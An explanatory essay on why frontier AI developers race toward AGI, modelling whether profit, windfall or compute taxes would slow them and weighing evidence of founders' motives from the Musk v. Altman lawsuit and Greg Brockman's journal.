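# Motives other than profit in the race to build advanced AI, and how far a profit tax could reach them

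## The race, the developers and the question of a profit tax

A small number of companies, most of them American, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Their leaders and many of their critics call the contest a race. In 2026 members of the US Congress proposed various taxes on these companies, mostly to raise money for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Some people hope a tax would also slow the race. Whether a profit tax could do so depends on why the companies are racing, and several of their founders give reasons other than profit.

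### What racing means

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. It is racing when it spends more or moves faster than it would if no rival could build advanced AI first.

In a race, the order of arrival decides who gets the prize, or the people running the companies believe it does. A developer that believes this has a reason to buy computing power before it has customers for it, and to cut safety tests short when a rival is about to release a model. In ordinary competition, two supermarkets can compete on price for decades and both stay in business, and neither gains anything lasting by opening a week before the other.

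Heavy spending alone does not prove that a developer is racing, because a developer without rivals would still spend a great deal on a product it expected to sell. Racing is defined by comparison with what the developer would do without rivals, which nobody can observe. Companies can also race when there is no prize for arriving first. If five companies build AGI within a year of each other and sell it at thin margins, they will still have raced for it.

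### The developers

Seven developers come up repeatedly in discussions of the race. They differ a good deal in who controls them and where their money comes from.

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, answers to a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints its board, while Microsoft, SoftBank and other outside investors supply its capital.
- Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a trust whose members own no stake in the company and can elect most of its directors; Amazon and Google are among its largest investors.
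- Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the shareholder votes and whose advertising and cloud businesses pay for the research.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, pays for its AI work out of advertising revenue, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes.
- xAI, the maker of the Grok models, is now part of the rocket company SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls and which raised a record $75 billion when it sold shares to the public in 2026.
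- Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 and now leads, lives on venture capital and set out to build no other product before a safe superintelligence.
- DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, belongs mainly to its founder Liang Wenfeng and grew up on money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he co-founded.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a public purpose stated in their charters. Under the law of Delaware, where both are incorporated, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose. The duty is loose, and only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, can sue to enforce it. Public benefit corporations pay the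 same corporate income tax as any other company. The form's main effect is to give directors legal room to slow a product down, or speed one up, for the sake of the stated purpose.

### Profit, economic rent and two kinds of tax

A profit tax falls on a company's revenue minus the costs it may deduct. A windfall tax falls only on profit above a set level. The two can affect investment differently, and splitting profit into two parts helps show why. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood separate the normal return, which investors require before they will take on a particular investment and its risk, from economic rent, which is any profit beyond that.

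Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on a new model, and its investors require a return of at least 10%, or $1 billion. The model brings in $15 billion. Profit is $5 billion, of which $1 billion is the normal return and $4 billion is rent. A profit tax at 21%, the US federal rate, takes $1.05 billion and leaves $3.95 billion. That is more than the investors require, so they would have invested even if they had foreseen the revenue and the tax. They would also have invested under a windfall tax of 50% on profit above $2 billion, which takes $1.5 billion.

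If the model would bring in only $11.2 billion, profit would be $1.2 billion and rent $0.2 billion. The 21% tax would take $252 million and leave $948 million, less than the $1 billion investors require, so they would not fund the model and it would not be built. The windfall tax would take nothing, so they would still fund it.

This is the reasoning behind a standard conclusion in public finance, that a tax on rent alone does not distort investment but a tax on the normal return does. Korinek and Lockwood add two warnings. The government would have to share in losses as fully as in gains, which is difficult to arrange. A very high return may also be a reward for risk rather than rent. If nine out of ten developers fail, part of the tenth one's enormous profit was needed to persuade investors to back any of them.

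Deductions matter as much as rates. US law now lets companies deduct the full cost of much of their equipment in the year they buy it, a rule called bonus depreciation. A company that is building data centres quickly can therefore report large earnings to shareholders and small ones to the tax authorities. American pre-tax corporate earnings grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30%, in the past year while corporate tax receipts collapsed, according to the Hindustan Times article *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch*. The article gives the larger write-offs as one reason forecasters had already expected receipts to fall.

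Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which sell mainly AI, make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet and Meta do make profits, but he cites estimates that put their effective federal rates at 7.9% and 3.6%.

### The 2026 debate on taxing AI

Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research centre, counts 34 possible taxes, from water fees on data centres to public ownership of AI companies. The proposals that drew the most attention in 2026 apply to profits, computing power, tokens or shares. The public seems receptive to new taxes. In one poll that Ramzanali cites, 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported them for AI and large technology companies.

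Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, came closest to proposing a profit tax aimed at AI. His Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced on 24 September 2026, would tax digital advertising revenue, AI usage (by the amount of data that models generate) and the "excess profits" of AI firms. The proceeds would go into a fund for job training and higher unemployment benefits. The tax on excess profits, a kind of windfall tax, would be 50%, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. The presidents of two large unions, the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, and the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo praised the bill in statements that Kelly's office published. The bill had no co-sponsors on 25 September, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026).

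Proposals to tax computing power have more support in Congress. Most would tax data centres, where developers train and run their models. Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* that Senator Warren wants an excise tax, a tax on a particular good or activity, that rises with a data centre's energy use. Senator Ron Wyden has drafted an excise tax on the gross receipts of data centre services, and his proposal would also deny data centres bonus depreciation and the research tax credit. Warren and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, joined him in releasing it, according to *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Akin.

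Unlike a tax on profit, a tax on revenue is due even when a company makes no profit. In the weaker of the two examples above, a 3% revenue tax would take $336 million, or 28% of the profit. The Cato Institute argues in *Senator Wyden's Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* that even a low single-digit rate could push the total tax on some data centres above 100% of their profits. Cato is a libertarian think tank that opposes the bill, but its arithmetic is plausible for any business with thin margins.

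Some supporters of a computing tax want it to slow AI development. According to *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, by ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes the tax, they hope a slower pace would give policymakers and workers time to adjust. ITIF replies that investment would move to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates, and that AI would advance worldwide at much the same pace. A country that taxed only profits would face a similar objection.

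Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two other House Democrats introduced a token tax on 7 August 2026. Tokens are the small units of text or other data that a model reads and produces, and developers commonly charge by the token. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Casar's office, explains that large AI companies would pay tax on the value of the tokens they sell or their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher, and that the rate would rise with unemployment. The money would fund public jobs. Ramzanali supports the bill. Casar had argued in May that the design "works even if employers fire workers before AI companies show a profit", as quoted in the Common Dreams article *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*. That is a fair point against relying on profit taxes for revenue in the next few years.

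Public shareholding goes furthest. Sen. Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a tax payable in shares, large enough to give the Treasury 50% of each company's equity. It would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, and Sanders values the resulting fund at nearly $7 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). A seven-member commission would vote the shares. Unlike an ordinary profit tax, the bill would therefore take control from the present owners as well as half their claim on future profits.

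President Trump has mused about a public stake, and OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April, though neither endorsed anything like Sanders's terms. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, found more doubt among senators. Angus King of Maine, for example, objected that a government with shares in a company would have a conflict of interest when deciding whether to regulate it.

Congress had enacted none of these taxes by the end of November 2026, but the midterm elections had changed their prospects. Democrats won both houses, with 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Wyden will take over the Senate Finance Committee, which handles tax law. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), another law firm's briefing, describes a standalone data centre tax as unlikely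 to pass but possible as part of a larger bill that Congress has to pass, such as the renewal of highway spending. Republican senators have proposed their own limits on data centre tax breaks. Taxes on data centres are therefore closer to becoming law than any tax on AI profits.

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. It lists AI-specific taxes among the risks to the company's business, according to Hindustan Times. This is weak evidence about how such taxes would affect the race. American companies list nearly every risk they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's risk factors run to more than 90 pages. A tax can also lower a company's value without changing how fast it works.

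### Would a tax on profits slow the race?

Gordon and Patel, two analysts at the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, give a reason to doubt it. They write that a tax on AI both slows the technology's adoption and raises revenue, and that the more it does of one, the less it can do of the other. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, they argue that a windfall tax, unlike taxes on computing power and tokens, would not discourage AI use, because "taxing a true windfall leaves the investment behind it intact". They add that such windfalls are hard to capture under the present tax system and that real revenue may be years away.

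That neutrality appeals to anyone who wants money for displaced workers, but looks like a defect to anyone who wants a slower race. The argument holds only for a true windfall, which is profit that nobody counted on when they invested, such as an oil company's gain when a war doubles the price of oil. The profit from building AGI first might be just as large, but developers and their investors expect it and spend money to improve their chance of getting it. A tax that halves an expected prize could reduce what they are willing to spend pursuing it, depending on how much of the prize is money and how much of the spending they can deduct.

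Lawmakers who want to stop the race outright have proposed a ban instead of a tax. In September 2026 Sanders and Casar, who had each already written a tax bill, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms people across most intellectual tasks. "You don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes," Sanders said, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

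One view is that developers race mostly for money, so a profit tax would slow them by reducing what the winner keeps. The opposing view is that they race mostly for other reasons, which a profit tax would not affect. Each view may be right about some developers and wrong about others. For example, a company that must keep persuading outsiders to buy its shares is in a different position from one whose founder controls the votes and funds research from advertising revenue.

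Apart from profit, the motive that developers' leaders cite most readily is fear that a worse rival, whether a careless company or a hostile government, will build AGI first. Other motives are the wish to control the technology or keep anyone else from controlling it, belief in the future that advanced AI will bring, and scientific prestige, including credit for making a discovery first. Money can still determine what a company does even if its leaders care mainly about these things, because its staff hope to sell their shares and its outside investors expect a return.

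## How a profit tax changes a developer's decision to race

A profit tax that halves the expected prize does not always reduce what a developer will spend to win it, because the government also bears part of the cost when the developer deducts its spending.

### A developer that wants only money

Suppose a developer can spend $10 billion for a 20% chance of winning $100 billion, or $20 billion for a 25% chance. The first option has an expected gain of $10 billion and the second $5 billion, so a developer that wants only money spends $10 billion. Now suppose a 50% profit tax applies, and the developer can deduct every dollar it spends and the government refunds its share of any loss. After tax, the prize is worth $50 billion and the two options cost $5 billion and $10 billion. The expected gains fall by half, to $5 billion and $2.5 billion, so the developer still spends $10 billion.

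In the textbook result, the tax halves the gain from every option, so the best option stays the best. Korinek and Lockwood describe the tax that would in theory come closest to this, a tax on cash flow that lets companies deduct all their investment at once but not their interest payments. They leave aside taxes meant to steer behaviour, including those meant to reduce existential risk from AI. The textbook result also assumes that the developer values only money.

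### A prize the tax cannot touch

Much of what a developer may want from winning never appears in its accounts. The money prize, V, is the profit it expects if it wins. The untaxed prize, B, is the value, in money, it puts on everything else that winning brings. If a developer would give up to $40 billion in profit for those other things, its B is $40 billion.

Let x be its spending on the race and p its chance of winning, which rises with x. The tax rate is t. The deductible share, d, is the fraction of racing costs that effectively reduces its tax bill. The developer's expected payoff is

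p[(1 − t)V + B] − (1 − dt)x

The tax cuts V to (1 − t)V and leaves B whole. A dollar of spending costs the developer 1 − dt dollars, because deducting d dollars saves it dt in tax. Dividing the whole expression by 1 − dt does not change which level of spending is best, and it gives

pR − x, where R = [(1 − t)V + B] / (1 − dt)

A taxed developer therefore behaves exactly as an untaxed one would if the prize were R, the effective prize. Without the tax the prize would be V + B, so the tax slows racing only if R is smaller than V + B. If m is the money share of the prize, V/(V + B), then R equals (V + B)(1 − mt)/(1 − dt), which is smaller than V + B only when d is smaller than m. So a profit tax slows a developer only if the deductible share of its costs is smaller than the money share of its prize.

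Whether a profit tax makes a developer race harder does not depend on the tax rate. If a 21% tax makes a developer race harder, a 50% tax with the same deductions will make it race even harder.

A developer with V = 60 and B = 40 has m = 0.6. A 50% tax reduces its prize from 100 to 30 + 40 = 70. If the developer can deduct none of its spending, R is 70. If it can deduct 60% (d = 0.6), each dollar of spending costs it 70 cents after tax, and R is 70/0.7 = 100, the same as without the tax. If it can deduct everything, each dollar costs 50 cents and R is 140.

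How much spending changes depends on how spending affects the chance of winning. Economists who study contests often assume that each contestant's chance equals its share of total spending. A developer that spends x against a rival's y then expects to gain Rx/(x + y) − x. It should keep spending until one more dollar adds one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when Ry/(x + y)² = 1. If the two developers are equal, x = y and each spends R/4. All of this spending counts as racing, since a developer with no rival could win by spending next to nothing.

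| Deductible share (d) | Effective prize, 50% tax | Spending by each developer | Effective prize, 21% tax | Spending by each developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 100 | 25 | 100 | 25 |
| 0 | 70 | 17.5 | 87.4 | 21.9 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 25 | 100 | 25 |
| 1 | 140 | 35 | 110.6 | 27.7 |

In the bottom row, the profit tax increases spending by 40%. With a 50% tax and full deductions, the government takes half of the money prize and pays half of the costs, so the tax doesn't change how much a developer that wants only money spends. The government also pays half the cost of pursuing the untaxed prize, but takes none of it if the developer wins. A mission-driven developer therefore spends more, because it can improve its chance of achieving its mission at half the cost.

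These illustrative numbers show that a profit tax could speed up a developer with strong motives besides profit, but they are not evidence that any developer has responded this way.

### Fear of a rival's win

The untaxed prize includes harm that a developer believes it prevents by winning. Suppose winning is worth W to a developer and a rival's win would cost it L, in money or in anything else it cares about. Its expected payoff before costs is

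p·W − (1 − p)L = p(W + L) − L

The final L is the same whatever the developer spends, so it does not affect the decision. The developer races as hard as it would if winning were worth W + L and losing did it no harm. If the feared harm is not a loss of profit, it belongs in B, which the tax does not reach. A developer could expect no profit from AGI and still race at full speed because it fears what someone else would do with it.

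In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) present a formal model in which competing firms race once their number passes a critical level, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A developer's eagerness to win is therefore weak evidence that it expects to benefit from winning.

### What American developers can deduct

US tax law favours companies that spend quickly. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, lets a company deduct the cost of research in the United States, including software development, in the year it spends the money. From 2022 to 2024, companies had to spread those costs over five years. The act also made full bonus depreciation permanent, including for chips and servers, which account for most of the cost of a typical AI data centre.

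Other costs take longer to deduct. Companies must spread the cost of a commercial building over 39 years and the cost of research abroad over 15. For investors who require a 10% annual return, the deductions for a building are worth about a quarter as much as an immediate deduction, and those for research abroad about half as much. But a research tax credit further reduces the tax bill for some spending on researchers' wages and rented computing, so d can exceed 1 for that spending.

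Alphabet and Meta can use their deductions immediately because they have large advertising profits to offset. Their d is probably between 0.9 and 1, and perhaps slightly higher where the research credit applies. A 15% minimum tax on the profits that very large companies report to shareholders may cancel some of the saving. If d is 1, any ordinary profit tax in this model has no effect on a developer that wants only money and speeds up one that also wants anything else.

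Deductions are worth less to developers that lose money, because the government does not refund losses. These developers can carry a loss forward indefinitely, without interest, and use it to offset up to 80% of taxable profit in any later year. A deduction that a company can use only after five years is worth about 62 cents on the dollar to investors who require 10% a year, and about 40 cents to investors who require 20%. It is worth nothing if the company never makes a profit. For OpenAI and Anthropic, a reasonable guess is that d lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Renting computing may raise it somewhat, because the cloud companies that rent out the chips are mostly profitable, so they can deduct the cost immediately and pass on part of the saving in lower prices.

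A loss-making developer with a money share of 0.6 would therefore probably slow down, but only a little. If d is 0.4, the current 21% tax reduces its effective prize from 100 to about 95.

### Where the model is weakest

B is the hardest quantity to measure because nobody can observe how much profit a developer's leaders would give up to win for other reasons, and those leaders have an interest in exaggerating it. V is also a guess, but investors put a price on it when they buy shares. It is also often unclear whose B matters, since a founder may care deeply about being first while the shareholders who pay for the race do not.

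The model also assumes that a developer can spend as much as it wants. A developer short of cash spends what it can raise, so its budget determines its pace, and the size of the prize matters only because it affects how much investors will provide.

Treating d as a fixed number is also a simplification. A loss-making developer may be able to use its past losses only if it wins, so spending more to win would also make its deductions more valuable. But the rule comparing d with m does not depend on the assumption that a developer's chance of winning equals its share of spending. That assumption affects only how much spending changes.

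### The case for taxing AI profits to slow the race

*Capping AGI profits*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed that governments cap extreme profits from AGI. The cap was meant to share the wealth democratically and, its proponent hoped, to discourage profit-motivated developers from building AGI at all. A cap is a 100% tax on profit above a set level. If it cut the money prize in the example from 60 to 10, and the developer still deducted all its costs at 21%, the developer's effective prize would fall from 110.6 to 60.6. Even a cap of zero would leave an effective prize of 50.6, because the developer would still want the untaxed 40 and the government would still be paying part of the cost. The proposal would therefore work well on its intended targets, developers that want mainly money, and could still slow the others.

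A more formal version of the argument appears in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which adds a windfall clause to an existing model of an AI race. A windfall clause is a company's commitment to give away a large share of any extremely large profits. Each developer in the model has a given level of capability and chooses how safely to work. Safety makes a disaster less likely but slows the developer down. The developer with the highest capability minus safety wins.

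The outcome depends on enmity, the model's measure of how bad a rival's win would be compared with a disaster. If all the developers know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety, meaning the chance of avoiding disaster, equals its lead in capability divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, that chance is 25%. If all the developers pledge half the prize to good causes, and regard money going to those causes as 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity falls to 0.5 and the chance rises to 40%.

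The pledge works by making it less bad to lose. In this model, a smaller prize for the winner does not change behaviour by itself, because safety slows developers down but does not cost them money. The pledge would therefore have no effect if developers regarded the donations as worthless. A tax would presumably have the same problem with developers who expect the government to waste the revenue.

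Bova and colleagues also assume that the winner can divide the whole prize and give part of it away. They suggest that the prize could be economic power as well as profit, but economic power is much harder to donate. Suppose only 60% of the prize is money and developers feel the same enmity about a rival winning the rest. Pledging half the money then raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 25% to 31%, and pledging all of it raises the chance to 47.5%. If the whole prize were money, the same pledges would raise the chance to 40% and 100%.

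The effect of a pledge also depends on who controls the money. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* points out that a chief executive who chose the causes could go from spending a few percent of the profits as he wished to directing perhaps half of them. He could not spend the pledged money on himself, but he might use it to pursue his political interests. Such a pledge moves money from V into B and may give him a stronger reason to win. A tax avoids this problem because the legislature decides how to spend the revenue.

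Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated how strongly racing might respond to a smaller prize. In the model, three developers each decide how much of their computing power to put into research that makes models more capable. Each has a business whose value it keeps whoever wins a commercial prize. A head start improves a developer's odds of winning the prize, but faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that leaves all three with nothing. When the prize makes up half of everything the three have at stake, each developer puts 50% of its computing power into research. When it makes up a quarter, each puts in 8.4%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%.

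This response is much stronger than in the two-developer contest, where spending changes in proportion to the effective prize. Gan's developers can lose everything in a catastrophe, so they give more weight to surviving when there is less to win. The starting values of 50% and 75% are assumptions, and Gan calls his calibration illustrative. The contest for the prize also explains less of the extra risk from racing if AI is less dangerous. That extra risk is measured against a pace that suits all three developers jointly. The contest explains on average 65% of it when the catastrophe probability at full speed is 75%, and 44% when the probability is 25%.

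Gan's model does not include a tax, but it shows which kind would have an effect. An ordinary profit tax would reduce the prize and the value of the developers' businesses by the same proportion, so the prize would still be half of what was at stake and the developers would race as fast as before. A windfall tax on the prize alone would have to take two-thirds of the prize to reduce that share to a quarter. If 40% of the prize were untaxed, the same rate on the rest would reduce the share only to 37.5%.

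Specialists in tax policy generally expect less of profit taxes. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of possible taxes, Faivre and Cen (2026) write that taxes on excess profits are usually not corrective, meaning they do not discourage a harmful activity by making it more expensive. They include catastrophic risk from frontier development among the harms that developers may impose on others without paying for them. They think a corrective tax should fall on the harmful activity itself or the closest thing to it that the government can measure. For racing, that would be spending on research or computing power. In the example, a 43% tax on racing spending, with no deductions, would reduce the effective prize from 100 to 70 whatever the developer's mix of motives.

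*Racing to Safety*, by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, also targets costs. It proposes a tax credit for AI safety research and would recover tax benefits from unsafe developers. It aims to make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, so slowing the race is not its main purpose. But taking back deductions from unsafe developers would lower their d.

Senator Wyden's proposal to deny data centres bonus depreciation would also lower d, but not by much. Under ordinary depreciation, a company deducts the cost of servers over about six tax years, and at a 10% discount rate the deduction keeps about 85% of its value. In the example with a 21% tax, a profitable developer's effective prize would fall from 110.6 to about 106, which is still more than with no profit tax.

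A tax that applied a higher rate to winnings than to costs could do more than one that applied the same rate to both. Suppose developers deduct all their costs now at 21%, and the government will later take 50% of the winner's profit. The effective prize is then 70/0.79, or about 89, compared with 110.6 under today's law. A tax on excess profits such as Senator Kelly's could work this way if companies could not also deduct their earlier racing costs from the new tax. Developers would also have to believe, while still spending, that the tax would be in force when one of them won.

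## Telling motives from statements and conduct

Whether a profit tax slows a developer depends partly on how much of what it hopes to win is money. Outsiders cannot measure that, so they have to judge from what the company's leaders say and what the company does.

### Why a stated mission is weak evidence

A frontier developer that cared only about profit would still have good reasons to publish a mission. Researchers with several well-paid offers may choose the employer whose purpose they admire. Regulators may go easier on a company that talks convincingly about safety, and donors and investors may fund a purpose they share.

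OpenAI's founders saw early that holding the moral high ground was useful. In September 2017, when they were discussing whether to set up a for-profit company, Elon Musk, a co-founder and then the main donor, told the others that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground", according to call notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). In January 2018 Greg Brockman, another co-founder and now OpenAI's president, told Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a non-profit because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground". A January 2026 court order quotes Brockman's remark (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*).

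The mission also helped OpenAI financially. Because OpenAI was a charity, donors could deduct their gifts from taxable income, and Musk gave about $38 million. Even now OpenAI may gain in court by seeming less commercial. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered it to give its opponents in several copyright cases testimony from Musk's lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that the testimony could show inconsistency about how commercial OpenAI's use of copyrighted works is.

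Conduct is ambiguous for a different reason. A developer that needs billions of dollars to pursue a mission behaves much like one that just wants to make billions. In 2017 OpenAI's founders concluded that building AGI would take far more money than donors would give, and some of them thought they would eventually have to raise $10 billion. A founder who wanted only to build safe AGI would have looked for investors at that point, and so would a founder who wanted only to get rich. Both would have offered investors a return and given shares to the best researchers. Their behaviour would differ only where money and mission conflict, for example if a profitable product seemed dangerous.

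### Four tests

An act is evidence for a motive only to the extent that it would be less likely without that motive. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer is equally likely to be driven by its mission or by money. If it publishes a safety plan, which 90% of mission-driven developers and 80% of money-driven ones would do, the chance that it is mission-driven rises from 50% to 53%. If it instead gives up a profitable product, which 50% of mission-driven developers and 10% of money-driven ones would do, the chance rises from 50% to 83%. Four tests help to identify this stronger kind of evidence.

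- The privacy test: was the statement private or public? A founder writing to himself has less reason to invent a noble motive than one writing a blog post, although people also flatter themselves in private.
- The cost test: did the act cost its author money? Turning down profit is better evidence than a speech. But the sum has to matter to the person who gives it up, and he must not be buying something else he wants, such as control.
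- The change test: did behaviour change when the money or the rival changed? A developer that slows down when its closest competitor drops out was probably racing that competitor. If its expected profit halves and it keeps the same pace, profit probably mattered little.
- The test of other explanations: would some other motive have led to the same act? If so, the act does little to separate the two.

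Private statements are not always reliable evidence of motive. In March 2019 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote privately to Musk about the company's new for-profit arm and said its investors were clear that they "should never expect a profit". The cap on what investors and staff could earn was above $250 billion, and the judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk this. Altman was writing to a donor whose goodwill he wanted, but he may also have meant the statement honestly, as a warning that investors might lose everything.

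### The lawsuit and its verdict

Musk v. Altman probably produced the fullest public record of a frontier developer's private discussions. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He first sued OpenAI early in 2024 and brought the federal case that August. He said he had given money to a non-profit that would share its technology openly, and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a closed, profit-making business. His claims against them and OpenAI were breach of charitable trust, two kinds of fraud, and unjust enrichment. He accused Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside backer, of helping them.

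Musk wanted as much as $134 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 conversion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Donors can rarely sue a charity that changes course. Sam Brunson, a law professor, told Fortune (2026) that their usual remedy is to stop donating, and that they can get around this limit by proving the charity lied to get the gift.

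Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed Musk to sue as a donor who, by his account, had attached conditions to his gifts. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that in March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit entity while the case went on, because it was "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed. In January 2026 she sent the case to trial. Her order was not a finding that Musk was right, because a judge at that stage must read disputed evidence in favour of the party resisting dismissal, in this case Musk.

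The trial lasted three weeks in Oakland, California, and the witnesses included Musk, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, so any harm had to have occurred after August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second. He argued that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023.

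The verdict leaves open whether OpenAI's leaders broke a promise. Musk said so at once, and he was right on this point. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* quotes OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, as claiming that the jury had confirmed the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jury had not decided that either.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unclear whether he has. The appeal that International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) described as under way in July belongs to a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. A different judge dismissed that case in June, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI writes on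 its page about the dispute that the court has "affirmed" the verdict against Musk. That probably refers to Gonzalez Rogers adopting the jury's finding, since OpenAI mentions no appeal ruling.

Musk donated $38 million to OpenAI and received no shares, which is good evidence that he wanted something other than profit from it. By the founders' own account, part of what he wanted was for someone other than Google to build AGI. He stopped his quarterly payments of $5 million in 2017, when the founders fell out over who would run OpenAI, so control probably mattered to him too.

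Musk's motive for the lawsuit is harder to determine. He asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, so he stood to gain nothing directly. But the remedies would have crippled a competitor of xAI, so he could have brought the same suit for purely commercial reasons. He complained publicly in 2020 that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI, yet did not sue until he had a competing company. That fits the commercial explanation, but it also fits his claim that he did not understand what had happened until 2023, the year Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion.

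### How lawyers shape the evidence

Each side in an American lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. The other side's lawyers search them for the few sentences that help their case, and the jury and the newspapers see those sentences first.

A September 2017 call between OpenAI's founders shows how quoting part of a statement can change its apparent meaning. Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the notes that OpenAI published in reply, Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is a B-corp (the founders' term for a public benefit corporation) or a C-corp (an ordinary company). The phrase therefore describes a for-profit company that Musk was keen to set up, though he also said that the non-profit should survive in some form. OpenAI also chose which extracts to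 publish, and cut passages from them.

The legal questions also limit what evidence comes out at trial. The court had to decide what OpenAI had promised Musk and when he should have known it had changed course, not why OpenAI hurried. Gonzalez Rogers made clear she did not want a debate over the dangers of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, so the founders' fears of an accident had little place in the trial.

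Procedural rules can also keep evidence of motive from a jury. Days before the trial, Musk allegedly texted Brockman that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". The judge kept the message from the jury because OpenAI's lawyers had not raised it while Musk was testifying, Local News Matters reported.

Even expert witnesses testified for one side. Musk's lawyers called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who testified that AGI's economic value gives companies enormous financial incentives to move first. Under cross-examination, he agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if his car company, Tesla, was developing AGI.

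The exhibits probably overstate greed, quarrels and broken promises, because lawyers look for them. They can show that a motive existed, since somebody wrote it down. They are much less useful for judging how strong it was compared with motives that nobody had a legal reason to submit as evidence.

### Greg Brockman's journal

The most discussed exhibit was a private journal that Brockman kept on his computer. In a 2017 entry, he wrote that this was the only chance "to get out from Elon", wondered whether he would choose Musk as the "glorious leader", and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

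Reporters date the entry differently. Local News Matters puts it in August 2017. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) gives 21 August 2018, almost certainly in error, since Musk had left the board six months earlier. The most reliable date is September 2017, which Gonzalez Rogers gives in her January 2026 order, because she had the exhibit before her.

The entry's meaning depends on when Brockman wrote it. On 20 September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless his co-founders committed to the non-profit, and Altman and Brockman assured him that they wanted to continue with it. If Brockman wrote the entry before that, he was weighing his share in a company that all the founders were openly planning. If he wrote it afterwards, he was thinking about his fortune just after telling Musk that he favoured a charity. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*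 (Atkins, 2026) places the entry days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. The wording fits the earlier date better, because it shows Brockman still deciding whether to accept Musk's terms, and those negotiations collapsed in September.

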